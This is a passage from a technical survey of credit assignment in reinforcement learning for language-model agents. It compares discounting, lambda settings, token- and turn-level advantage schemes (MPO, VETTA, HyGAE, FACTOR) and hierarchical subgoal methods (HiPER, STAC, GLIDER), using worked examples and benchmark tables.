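| Search (4 tokens) | 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.104 | −0.104 + 0.9405 × 0.585 = 0.446 |

In the middle column, the critic's predictions inside a turn cancel, so with both inner parameters at 1, the first token of each turn gets exactly the advantage that turn-level GAE would give the whole turn. Later tokens can get a different advantage. Suppose the prediction stays at 0.4 until the fifth token of the title identifies the bed, then jumps to 0.89. The first five tokens each receive 0.585, and the remaining 15 each receive 0.095 because the prediction has already risen.

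The episode's last TD error reaches the first token of the search with a weight of $0.9405^2=0.88$. If the factor of 0.9405 applied at every token instead, the weight would be $0.9405^{29}=0.17$. In a 64-turn episode, dual discounting gives a weight of about 2%, however long the turns are, so early turns still depend mainly on the critic.

Verlog's agents trained on episodes of more than 400 turns. Across three sets of game-like tasks, they learned more effectively and efficiently than agents trained without dual discounting. Chen and colleagues studied rewards and exploration, so their results provide little evidence about the choice of discount.

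*VAGEN* (2025), a method for agents that process images, also separates the two levels, but in two passes. It first computes an advantage for each turn, then adds this advantage to the TD error of the turn's last token and runs token-level GAE backwards through the turn. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95 per token, the first token of a 20-token turn receives only 38% of the turn's advantage, so the bias towards later words can return. Setting the token-level $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 avoids this.

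### The discount changes the goal, and lambda changes the estimate

The formulas multiply $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ together, so they can look interchangeable. But $\gamma$ is part of the definition of the return, and changing it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose one shopping policy checks several beds, takes ten turns and succeeds 90% of the time. Another buys the first plausible bed, takes three turns and succeeds 70% of the time. Their values at the start are:

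| Discount per turn | Careful policy | Quick policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

At 0.95 the quick policy is better, and a perfect critic would only help the agent learn it sooner.

If the critic is exact, $\lambda$ doesn't affect these values. Each later TD error averages zero because the policy's actions do, on average, as well as the critic predicts, so giving those errors more or less weight changes the noise but not the average. With an inexact critic, a lower $\lambda$ also adds bias, which shrinks as the critic improves.

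Some software blurs this distinction. Shen and colleagues note that several systems for training on human preferences leave the final reward undiscounted but use a $\gamma$ slightly below 1 inside GAE to reduce noise on long responses. The lower $\gamma$ is a choice about how to compute the advantage estimate, but the bias it adds doesn't go away as the critic improves.

### When finishing sooner is part of the task

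Liu and colleagues tested the effect of $\gamma$ in a game where an agent must find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the game tells the agent whether the number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a version of REINFORCE that computes a discounted return for each turn, then normalises these returns over all the turns in the batch. With lower values of $\gamma$, the agent made fewer guesses, and its games approached the length of a binary search. They put the optimum at $\log_2 50\approx5.6$ turns, but this is a rough guide, since a perfect binary search over 50 numbers needs 4.9 guesses on average and six at most. Nobody had to show the agent the strategy, because the discount made long games less valuable and so favoured binary search, which keeps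 games short.

GRPO can't use this discount directly because it treats the whole interaction as a single action. There are no later steps to discount, so $\gamma$ is effectively 1. Liu and colleagues point out that developers who use GRPO tune the maximum number of turns instead.

A developer could also multiply the final reward by $\gamma$ once for each turn after the first before comparing attempts. However, GRPO can exaggerate small differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all succeed, three of them in three turns and one in four. With $\gamma=0.95$, their rewards are 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.86. After normalisation, the slower attempt has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only attempt to fail.

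### Choosing lambda for turns and tokens

The weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ sum to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly the number of steps over which credit travels. For MPO, Ren and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.80 between turns, so credit travels about five turns, and to 0.95 between tokens, so it travels about 20 tokens. They set $\gamma=1$ throughout. MPO uses the first $\lambda$ to calculate each turn's advantage and the second to adjust credit within the turn.

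They varied one value at a time on a 4-billion-parameter search agent. These are the percentages of tasks solved in one attempt:

| λ between turns | λ within a turn | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 48.08 | 39.47 | 9.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 47.51 | 38.92 | 9.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 46.36 | 37.26 | 8.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 46.25 | 37.92 | 8.15 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 47.67 | 38.23 | 8.43 |

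Ren and colleagues' chosen pair of values did best on every benchmark, which they interpret as a balance between noise and lost credit. Oddly, though, raising $\lambda$ from 0.80 to 0.85 hurt more than lowering it to 0.60. With one training run per setting, differences of one or two points may be chance. The sweep is better evidence for tuning the two values separately than for these particular numbers.

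*VETTA* uses much longer traces. It runs GAE separately for turns and tokens before combining the results, with $\gamma=\lambda=0.95$ for turns and $\gamma=\lambda=1$ for tokens. It uses the same values on all four of its benchmarks, which include text and image tasks, so they don't seem to need much adjustment from task to task. MPO's sweep stopped at 0.85 between turns, so it doesn't show how 0.95 would have done there.

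Length causes a similar problem in single-answer reasoning, which has no turn boundaries. *VAPO* (2025), a PPO-based method from ByteDance for training on long mathematical solutions, points out that with $\lambda=0.95$, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$. Updates to earlier tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions, including their errors. But a $\lambda$ high enough for long solutions would make the estimates for short ones noisier than necessary.

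VAPO therefore chooses $\lambda$ separately for each response, so that the sum of the weights is proportional to the response's length $l$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha l\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between noise and bias. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, a 100-token response gets $\lambda=0.98$ and a 10,000-token response gets $\lambda=0.9998$. The final TD error reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.13 in both responses, because for long responses $\lambda^l$ is close to $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which doesn't depend on $l$.

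This formula applies only to the policy's advantages. VAPO trains the critic with $\lambda=1$, so the critic learns from complete returns and doesn't inherit its own earlier errors. MPO copies this separation. VAPO also changed the clipping, the loss and the way it samples solutions, so its overall score doesn't isolate the adaptive $\lambda$'s contribution. But VAPO's use of $\lambda$ below 1 on long responses suggests that Li and colleagues' rule of fixing both parameters at 1.0 is too strict for $\lambda$, at least when the critic is well trained.

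### The case for no discount at all

Nearly all systems for training language models set $\gamma=1$, according to Yang and colleagues. A response always ends, when the model emits its end-of-text token or reaches the length limit, so its return stays finite without the discount that an endless task would need. When the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, setting $\gamma=1$ means the agent optimises its success rate, which is usually what its developers measure.

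Ren and colleagues proved that setting $\gamma=1$ gives the token-level and turn-level processes the same return. A discount also penalises length even when it is useful, which is risky when extra reasoning or another search could prevent a mistake. To reduce noise, developers can instead lower $\lambda$, which doesn't change the objective.

The number-guessing and Food Preparation results show the drawback of $\gamma=1$, under which a solution in six turns is worth no more than one in 40. Yang and colleagues consider $\gamma<1$ a simple way to control length that researchers have barely explored in language models. If speed matters, the evidence favours discounting between turns, where each step requires a real interaction, but not between tokens within a turn.

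Another way to encourage speed is to subtract a fixed penalty for every turn, much as Wei and colleagues penalized their agent for extra searches. If a failed episode earns a reward of 0, discounting leaves it at 0 however long the episode lasts, but a penalty per turn makes a long failure worse than a short one. An agent with a poor chance of success may therefore learn to give up early.

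## How should a turn's credit be divided among its tokens?

Broadcasting gives every token in a turn the same credit, even if one word decided the outcome. Four methods from 2026 combine turn-level credit with token-level information so that some words count for more than others. VETTA, MPO and FACTOR keep the turn's average credit fixed, while HyGAE lets it change.

### Where a critic's predictions vary

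Ren and colleagues measured how much a critic's predictions vary within turns and between them. They used 2,048 episodes, containing 16,323 turns, from eight checkpoints of one MPO training run with a 4-billion-parameter search agent. For each episode, they split the variance of the predictions into the spread of the turns' averages and the spread of tokens around their turn's average. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance and were larger than differences within turns in 93.8% of episodes. Weighting every turn equally, regardless of length, raised the median only slightly, to 90.2%.

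One number per turn therefore captures most of what this critic predicts about how an episode is going, which is a good reason to pass long-range credit from turn to turn. The tokens within a turn may still deserve different credit, because an advantage depends on changes in value, while the 89.5% describes levels. For example, if the prediction rose by 0.005 with every token across ten turns of ten tokens each, differences between turns would make up 99% of the variance, but 90 of the 99 changes would happen within turns.

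Ren and colleagues' other statistics are mixed. Turn boundaries accounted for only 9.2% of the squared changes between neighbouring tokens. Boundaries are rare, so a typical change at a boundary is still much larger than a typical change between neighbouring tokens within a turn. But the average change at a boundary exceeded the average range of predictions within a turn in only 22.4% of episodes.

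The figures also describe a critic's predictions, not true values. Ren and colleagues trained the critic to predict the final reward at every token, so its target was constant throughout an episode. A critic that had learned little about individual words would also predict nearly the same reward at every token in a turn.

### The centred correction

MPO and VETTA both start from the turn's advantage and add a token-level correction that averages zero over the turn:

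$$\hat A_{k,i}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\big(A_{k,i}^{\text{tok}}-\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}\big)$$

Here $A_k^{\text{turn}}$ is the advantage of turn $k$, $A_{k,i}^{\text{tok}}$ is a token-level advantage for its $i$-th token, and $\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}$ is the average of those token advantages over the turn. The constant $\alpha$, which MPO calls $\beta$, sets the strength of the correction. For a turn of three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

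| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advantage | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Token advantages | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Token advantages minus their mean | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Centred correction, α = 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Centred correction, α = 3 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plain addition | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Plain addition raises the turn's average from 0.6 to 0.8 because the token advantages also contain an estimate of how well the whole turn went, so the final reward is counted twice. Centring removes the part that the tokens share and keeps the differences between them. *VETTA* and Ren and colleagues both show that the centred credits are closer to the scaled token advantages, in squared distance, than any other token credits with the required average. This makes the formula a natural choice, but it doesn't show that credits should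 stay close to the token advantages.

To calculate token advantages, MPO uses one critic for both levels and a token-level trace that stops at the end of the turn. VETTA's critic has separate outputs for turn values and token values, and its token-level trace runs to the end of the episode. Even with this longer trace, what happens after the turn doesn't affect VETTA's correction. VETTA sets $\gamma=\lambda=1$ for tokens, so later events add the same amount to the advantage of every token in the turn, and centring removes that amount. The correction then depends only on how the critic's predictions differ between points in the turn.

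### Which tokens gain from it

Take the earlier 20-token turn in which one word, "queen" or "twin", decides whether a purchase succeeds. The agent writes "queen", the turn's advantage is +0.5, and the critic is exact, so its prediction rises by 0.5 at that word and stays constant otherwise. With $\alpha=1$, the tokens receive:

| Position of "queen" | λ within the turn | "queen" | Tokens before it | Tokens after it |
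|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 5th | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 20th | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 20th | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.37 to 0.65 | none |

Broadcasting would give every token 0.5. The correction raises the credit of the deciding word and lowers that of the words after it. It also raises the credit of earlier words, because the trace carries credit backwards. If the deciding word comes last and $\lambda=1$, the correction has no effect. With $\lambda$ slightly below 1, the deciding word still gets more credit than words well before it. This may be one reason MPO did slightly better with $\lambda=0.95$ than with $\lambda=1$.

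The credit given to individual tokens can look odd. In a successful ALFWorld episode from *VETTA*, the agent picks up a book from a desk, and the turn's advantage is 2.348. In the command, "take" gets a correction of +0.180 and "from" gets −0.695. The command's grammar nearly forces "from", so the negative number is unlikely to mark a mistake. The correction compares predictions at different points in the text and doesn't measure what would have happened with another word in that place. A nearly forced word has almost no gradient, so an odd weight on it does little harm.

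Centring also offers no protection against a critic that is wrong inside a turn. In Ren and colleagues' example of a four-token turn with only one real choice, the turn-level estimate correctly gave the better token +0.05. MPO's full estimator adds the correction, however. At its usual settings, the better token has a token-level advantage of 0.021 and the turn's average is 0.148, so it receives

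$$0.05+(0.021-0.148)=-0.077$$

The average over the turn is still 0.05, but the three fixed tokens have no gradient, so the update makes the better token less likely.

### HyGAE's weighted average

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, take a weighted average of the two levels instead. Their method, HyGAE, trains agents that work from images, in puzzles, navigation and simulated robot tasks. Each token receives

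$$w\,A_k^{\text{turn}}+(1-w)\,A_{k,i}^{\text{tok}},\qquad 0\le w\le 1$$

With the default $w=0.5$, the three tokens in the earlier example get 0.55, 0.25 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.4, halfway between the turn-level estimate of 0.6 and the token-level average of 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues defend this by proving that any $w$ gives the correct gradient on average if both sets of advantages are exact. The proof requires each turn's discount to equal the token discount compounded over the turn's length. For any discount below 1, that amounts to discounting per token, which penalizes long turns.

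Real estimates aren't exact. HyGAE's bounds give the turn-level estimate a smaller worst-case bias than the token-level estimate but a larger worst-case variance, so mixing the two can balance these errors. On this view, both are imperfect estimates of how good the turn was, and there is no reason to let one of them set the average alone. The case for centring is stronger when the turn-level estimate is clearly more accurate. HyGAE's experiments with $w$ can't settle the matter, because changing $w$ also changed the critic's training targets.

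### FACTOR: fix the amount, then place it

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, use another source of token-level information, the environment's response. For example, after a shopping agent clicks on a bed, the page shows the bed's size and price. Their method, SERL, gives this page to a teacher, a recent copy of the policy, and calculates how much the page changes the teacher's probability for each token of the click. Tokens that the page makes more likely get larger updates if the attempt went well and smaller penalties if it went badly.

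The teacher's input includes the result of the action, which was not available to the agent when it chose the action. Training the agent to copy the teacher outright could therefore teach it to rely on information it won't have. Li and colleagues limit this risk by using the reward to set the direction of each reweighted update and the teacher to set only its size. They apply the weights only to the tokens of the command, not to the reasoning before it, and phase them out during training.

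SERL's weights don't have to average 1 within a command, so a confident teacher can change how much credit a command gets as well as how that credit is divided among its tokens. Ma and colleagues found that a command's average weight differed from 1 by a median of 6.7%, and by more than 10% for 28% of commands. FACTOR keeps SERL's teacher but sets the amount of credit separately from its division among tokens.

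The credit $c_k$ to be divided among the tokens of turn $k$ is the turn's TD error with $\gamma=1$. FACTOR replaces the value at the start of the episode with the baseline $b$ used for the whole-episode advantage, so the credits add up to the episode's return minus $b$. Errors in the intermediate predictions can move credit from one turn to another but can't change the total.

The next step compares the teacher and the agent. With $f$ as the environment's feedback, each token of the command has a gap

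$$\Delta_i=\log\pi_T(y_i\mid s,f,y_{<i})-\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})$$

FACTOR clips the gap to between −3 and 3 and reverses its sign if the turn's credit is negative, which gives a score $z_i$. It then turns the scores into weights:

$$\omega_i=(1-\eta)+\eta\,L\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the command, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the teacher influences the split. The fractions sum to 1, so the weights average 1, and no weight can be negative. Each token's advantage is $\omega_i c_k$.

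Suppose a three-token command has gaps of 1, 0 and 0, and $\eta=0.5$. The weights depend on the sign of the turn's credit:

| Turn credit | Weights | Token advantages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 1.36, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.6 |
| −0.6 | 0.73, 1.13, 1.13 | −0.44, −0.68, −0.68 | −0.6 |

The word that the teacher favours gets the most credit when the turn helped and the least blame when it hurt. An action-mean loss then uses the turn's average credit in the training objective, so that longer commands don't count for more.

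FACTOR's weights can't be negative, so every token in the command keeps the sign of the turn's credit. A centred correction can reverse the sign, as in the earlier example, where $\alpha=3$ gave the second token −0.3 in a turn worth +0.6. FACTOR's restriction limits the damage from a mistaken teacher, but it also prevents FACTOR from discouraging one bad word in a good command.

Ma and colleagues tested whether tokens with higher weights have more effect on the return. In ALFWorld commands with positive credit, they replaced either the quarter of tokens with the highest weights or the quarter with the lowest. Replacing the highest-weighted tokens lowered the return by 13.7 percentage points more than replacing the lowest-weighted ones. The difference was still 10.2 points after they matched tokens by the probability the model assigned them. Verbs and object names tend to have high weights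 and would count as important under most schemes, so this result suggests that the weights are sensible but doesn't show that they divide credit exactly.

### Removing one part at a time

The cleanest comparison of centring with plain addition comes from *VETTA*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop with several versions of the advantage. The versions that combine the two levels used $\alpha=3$:

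| Advantage given to the policy | Critic outputs trained | Success rate (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centred token correction | Both | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Turn plus token, plain addition | Both | 55.0 | 79.0 |
| Token only | Both | 67.4 | 84.9 |
| Turn only | Both | 59.8 | 74.5 |
| Token only | Token | 44.8 | 56.8 |
| Turn only | Turn | 68.0 | 84.5 |

Centring improved the success rate by 17.8 points over plain addition, which did worse than either level alone with the same critic. But $\alpha=3$ makes this a severe test of plain addition, which then triples the token-level estimate of how the whole turn went and can let it outweigh the turn-level estimate. A comparison at $\alpha=1$ would show how much of plain addition's poor result comes from the tripling.

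The advantage of combining the levels is less certain. The centred version beat turn-only credit with its own critic by 4.8 points on 500 tasks, but sampling of tasks alone gives each figure a standard error of about two points. Training an extra critic output that the policy never used raised the result for token-only credit by 22.6 points and lowered that for turn-only credit by 8.2, so changes to the critic can matter as much as the rule for combining advantages. The ranking also depends on the measure. Two of the single-level versions had higher task scores than the centred one, but those scores count partial matches, while training rewarded only complete success.

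Ren and colleagues varied the strength of MPO's correction on their 4-billion-parameter search agent. At zero, the method reduces to broadcasting. These are the percentages of tasks solved in one attempt:

| Strength of correction | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.80 | 34.20 | 7.88 |
| 0.5 | 44.13 | 37.24 | 8.26 |
| 1 | 48.08 | 39.47 | 9.92 |
| 1.5 | 46.23 | 38.26 | 8.93 |
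| 2 | 45.14 | 37.05 | 8.11 |

The correction added 6.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus at its best setting. The size of the gain is uncertain because each setting had only one training run. But all four runs with a correction beat the run without one on all three benchmarks, which would be unlikely if the correction did nothing. The decline above 1 has two possible causes. A stronger correction exaggerates the differences between tokens, and it also shrinks the turn-level part because MPO rescales all advantages in a batch afterwards.

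FACTOR's experiments can separate the value of turn credit from the value of token weights. Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent three times per setting and always evaluated the final checkpoint. These are the success rates:

| Version | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |
| Equal credit for every turn | 89.9 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
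| Equal weights for every token | 92.2 | 80.8 | 46.8 |
| Turn credits shuffled within the episode | 90.8 | 82.5 | 44.9 |
| Tokens shuffled before scoring | 90.3 | 80.7 | 45.6 |

Removing the turn credits lowered performance by 2.5 points on average, and removing the token weights lowered it by 1.2. On ALFWorld, equal token weights did as well as the teacher's. The appendix gives two results for one of the three ALFWorld runs with equal weights, 91.8% and 92.5%, so the teacher's weights could still help by a few tenths of a point.

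Shuffling the weights among tokens lowered ALFWorld success by 1.7 points, so the weights do influence training there, but the original weights brought no gain over equal weights. On WebShop, assigning turn credits to the wrong turns did no harm, although replacing them with equal credit lowered performance by 1.9 points. The benefit of turn credits there may therefore not come from identifying the right turns.

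### Why token credit helped MPO more than FACTOR

The two methods divide credit over very different amounts of text. MPO's correction applies to everything the agent writes, including its reasoning, in episodes of up to 32,768 tokens. FACTOR's weights apply only to commands, and the reasoning before a command still receives the advantage of the whole episode. About half of the ALFWorld commands had ten tokens or fewer. Broadcasting adds little noise to a short command, so token weights have less to remove.

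FACTOR also uses its weights in only 39 of its 150 training steps, and their strength falls from 0.55 to almost zero over those steps. MPO applies its correction throughout its 300 steps. Even with equal weights, FACTOR keeps a separate loss from SERL that moves the agent's probabilities for command tokens towards the teacher's. The agent may already learn from this loss some of what it could learn from the weights.

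The task seems to matter too. When *VETTA* varied the strength of its centred correction, the two benchmarks responded in opposite directions:

| α | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 89.1 | 65.7 |
| 3 | 79.8 | 73.8 |

The paper suggests that turn-level credit already provides most of what the agent needs in ALFWorld, where actions have clear results, while the wording of a search or the choice of a product matters more in WebShop. FACTOR's results fit this explanation, since its token weights helped on WebShop but not on ALFWorld. Search agents like MPO's also depend on the wording of their queries. The evidence from VETTA is limited, however, because the sweep didn't include zero and each setting had only one training run. At $\alpha=1$, the centred version scored lower on WebShop than token-only credit did in the earlier comparison, so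 its lead there depends on a value of $\alpha$ that would have hurt performance on ALFWorld.

Finally, MPO and FACTOR use different token-level signals. MPO's critic learns from final rewards, so its predictions can reflect which words tend to precede success. FACTOR's teacher measures which words the environment's response makes more predictable. If a page repeats the name of the product the agent clicked, the teacher may give that name more weight whether or not the product was a good choice. The sign of the turn's credit corrects for this only for the command as a whole. Running FACTOR with MPO's critic-based correction instead of the teacher's weights would show how much of the disagreement comes from the signal, but neither paper includes this experiment.

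## What does a further level of subgoals add?

Even when each whole turn counts as one action, a long software repair task spreads credit over about 64 decisions. If the agent also chose a subgoal every eight turns, it would make only about eight decisions at the top level. Several methods therefore have the model write a subgoal, such as "find a knife", that guides its commands for several turns. Such a subgoal works like an option, as Sutton and colleagues define it, one level above the turn.

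### Three decisions in every turn

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to make three decisions per turn. The model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the subgoal, then a command for the environment. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal word for word, and after SWITCH it writes a new one.

Let $q_t$ be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, $g_t$ the subgoal and $a_t$ the command. The probability of the turn is then

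$$\pi_\theta(q_t\mid s_t,g_{t-1})\;\pi_\theta(g_t\mid s_t)^{q_t}\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,g_t)$$

The exponent drops the subgoal's probability when the agent only copies it. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the policy gradient splits into three parts, each with its own advantage:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t A^{\text{switch}}_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(q_t\mid s_t,g_{t-1})+q_t A^{\text{high}}_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(g_t\mid s_t)+A^{\text{low}}_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,g_t)\Big]$$

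All the tokens of a decision share its advantage. HiPER therefore still broadcasts, but over a few words at a time.

### Credit at two time scales

HiPER calculates these advantages with hierarchical advantage estimation (HAE), which uses one critic with two outputs. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ predicts the return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,g)$ predicts it when the agent is working on subgoal $g$.

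For subgoals, HAE treats all the turns under one subgoal as a single long step. If subgoal $k$ starts at turn $b_k$, lasts $D_k$ turns and collects discounted reward $R_k$, its TD error is

$$\delta^{\text{high}}_k=R_k+\gamma^{D_k}V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}})-V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k})$$

GAE then runs from subgoal to subgoal. For commands, it runs from turn to turn and stops when the subgoal ends:

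$$\delta^{\text{low}}_t=r_t+\gamma V^{\text{next}}_t-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,g_t),\qquad V^{\text{next}}_t=\begin{cases}V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1},g_t)&\text{if the subgoal continues}\\V^{\text{high}}(s_{t+1})&\text{if it ends}\end{cases}$$

One of Peng and colleagues' sample episodes comes from ALFWorld, where the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It takes seven turns and three subgoals. Suppose success earns 1, $\gamma=1$, $\lambda=0.95$ at both levels, and $V^{\text{high}}$ has the values below:

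| Subgoal | Turns | $V^{\text{high}}$ at the start | TD error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a knife | 1–3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.480 |
| Clean the knife | 4–5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.295 |
| Put it on the side table | 6–7 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.100 |

Under the first subgoal, the agent visits a table with no knife, then a table with one, and picks up the knife. If $V^{\text{low}}$ is 0.55, 0.50 and 0.65 before these three commands, their advantages are +0.138, +0.198 and +0.050.

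Suppose the agent drops the knife on the wrong table at the end and earns 0. The advantage of "find a knife" falls from +0.48 to −0.42, but the three commands under it keep the same credit. Later events can affect that credit only by changing the critic's future predictions.

The switching decision uses both outputs. With $\beta_t$ as the probability of switching, its advantage is

$$\hat A^{\text{switch}}_t=(q_t-\beta_t)\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,g_{t-1})\big)$$

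Once the agent holds the knife, the subgoal "find a knife" is out of date. If a new subgoal is worth 0.7, the old one is worth 0.6, and $\beta_t$ is 0.3, switching to the new subgoal gets +0.07 and keeping the old one gets −0.03.

### What the proofs cover

Peng and colleagues prove that HAE gives the correct gradient on average if the critic is exact and $\lambda=1$ at both levels. They also prove that, under the same conditions, a command's advantage varies no more than under ordinary ("flat") GAE, which ignores subgoals.

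Suppose cleaning and placing the knife succeeds half the time, purely by chance. At $\lambda=1$, flat GAE gives the command that picked up the knife an advantage of +0.5 if the rest succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. HAE's estimate for that command stops at the end of the subgoal, so the advantage is 0 every time.

Lowering $\lambda$ in flat GAE could also reduce this noise, so the theorem doesn't show that subgoals are necessary. The theorem covers only commands. At $\lambda=1$, a subgoal's advantage is the full return minus a prediction, so it still includes noise from the rest of the episode.

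HAE also depends heavily on the critic's predictions at the points where subgoals change. When Peng and colleagues paired a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with a 0.5-billion-parameter critic instead of one its own size, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.3% to 87.5%. On tasks that involve moving two objects, it fell from 91.3% to 39.3%.

### Results, and how much the prompt explains

These are the average success rates over three training runs, in percent. Peng and colleagues took the GiGPO figures, and some of the PPO and GRPO figures for WebShop, from the GiGPO paper.

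| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 56.8 | 85.4 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 67.4 | 90.8 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 71.4 | 97.4 | 83.3 |

HiPER led by 4.0 to 8.6 points. The 4-point lead on WebShop is uncertain because HiPER's runs there had a standard deviation of 9 points. The larger ALFWorld gains were on tasks with several stages, such as those with two objects, where the 7B agent's success rose from 79.2% with GiGPO to 95.5% with HiPER.

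The baselines used a different prompt, ReAct, which asks the model to reason freely before each command. HiPER's prompt asks for only the three decisions. Peng and colleagues therefore retrained the baselines with HiPER's prompt, using the 1.5B model on ALFWorld:

| Method | ReAct prompt (%) | Subgoal prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | not tested | 95.3 |

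The prompt alone accounts for 13.1 points of the 27.1-point gap between ordinary PPO and HiPER. It helps only after training; it lowered the untrained model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%. Part of its benefit may come from shorter responses, which spread the credit over fewer tokens.

HAE doesn't account for all of the remaining 14 points either. HiPER also subtracts a small penalty from the reward whenever the agent writes KEEP, to stop it from holding one subgoal for the whole episode. Without this penalty, HiPER's success rate was 76.6%, below that of PPO with the same prompt. The best penalty was 0.3 per KEEP, compared with a reward of 10 for success. It reduces the total reward for long episodes, much like a fixed penalty per turn, and the baselines had no such penalty. A fair test of HAE would give PPO a similar one.

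An agent can also avoid the penalty by rewording its subgoal. In Peng and colleagues' WebShop example, the first subgoal repeats most of the shopping request, and the agent later switches to a slightly reworded version. We can't tell from one episode whether the penalty caused this, but a switch need not mark a new stage of the task.

### Do the subgoals need to last?

Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, retrained HiPER without the KEEP penalty on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Its subgoals on ALFWorld lasted only 1.7 turns on average, but it succeeded 83.3% of the time, against 59.1% for GiGPO and 37.5% for GRPO. In one of the three runs, the agent succeeded 81% of the time even though only 1.6% of its outputs had a valid format by the end. Most of HiPER's lead here therefore can't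 depend on subgoals that last many turns. The experiment had no PPO baseline, so it doesn't separate the benefit of HAE from the benefit of having a critic.

STAC makes subgoals last longer. It subtracts 0.1 from the normalised switching advantage if the agent replaces a subgoal after one turn or keeps one that has lasted at least eight. The environment's reward and the other advantages stay the same. Average subgoal length rose to 4.0 turns, and success rose to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop. On the two-object tasks, success rose from 23.1% with HiPER to 81.1% with STAC, although HiPER's result varied greatly between runs.

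These figures use the best checkpoint of each run. At the end of training, STAC's lead on ALFWorld was 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 15.9. The penalty for switching early produced most of the gain, and the benefit of the other penalty was too small to establish with three runs.

HiPER's penalty and STAC both raised success, although HiPER's penalty discourages keeping a subgoal and STAC mainly discourages dropping one. The models differ, so HiPER's may have held its subgoals too long and STAC's not long enough. Or HiPER's penalty may have helped mainly by shortening episodes.

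### GLIDER's planner and actor

*Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents GLIDER, a method for learning subgoals from recorded episodes. One language model serves as both planner and actor, depending on its prompt. The planner reads the task and writes a subgoal. The actor reads only the subgoal and the current observation, and writes a command.

The planner's reward is the total reward the environment gives while the actor works on the subgoal. The actor gets 1 for completing the subgoal and 0 otherwise. Each role has a sentence-level critic adapted from ArCHer's offline version. The planner and actor both learn by advantage-weighted imitation, with the same weight on every token in a subgoal or command. An advantage of +1 gives a weight of 2.75 and an advantage of −1 gives 0.36, so the actor still imitates poor commands to some extent.

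Before this stage, the model imitates expert episodes that GPT-4 has divided into subgoals. On new variants of ScienceWorld tasks, the full method scored 68.3 out of 100 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 52.3 for the best baseline, ETO. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, it scored 75.4 against ETO's 64.2.

Hu and colleagues also trained the Llama model on ScienceWorld with and without subgoals:

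| Training | Without subgoals | With subgoals | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.9 | 50.2 | 8.3 |
| Offline reinforcement learning only | 50.2 | 57.1 | 7.0 |
| Both | 53.9 | 68.3 | 14.4 |

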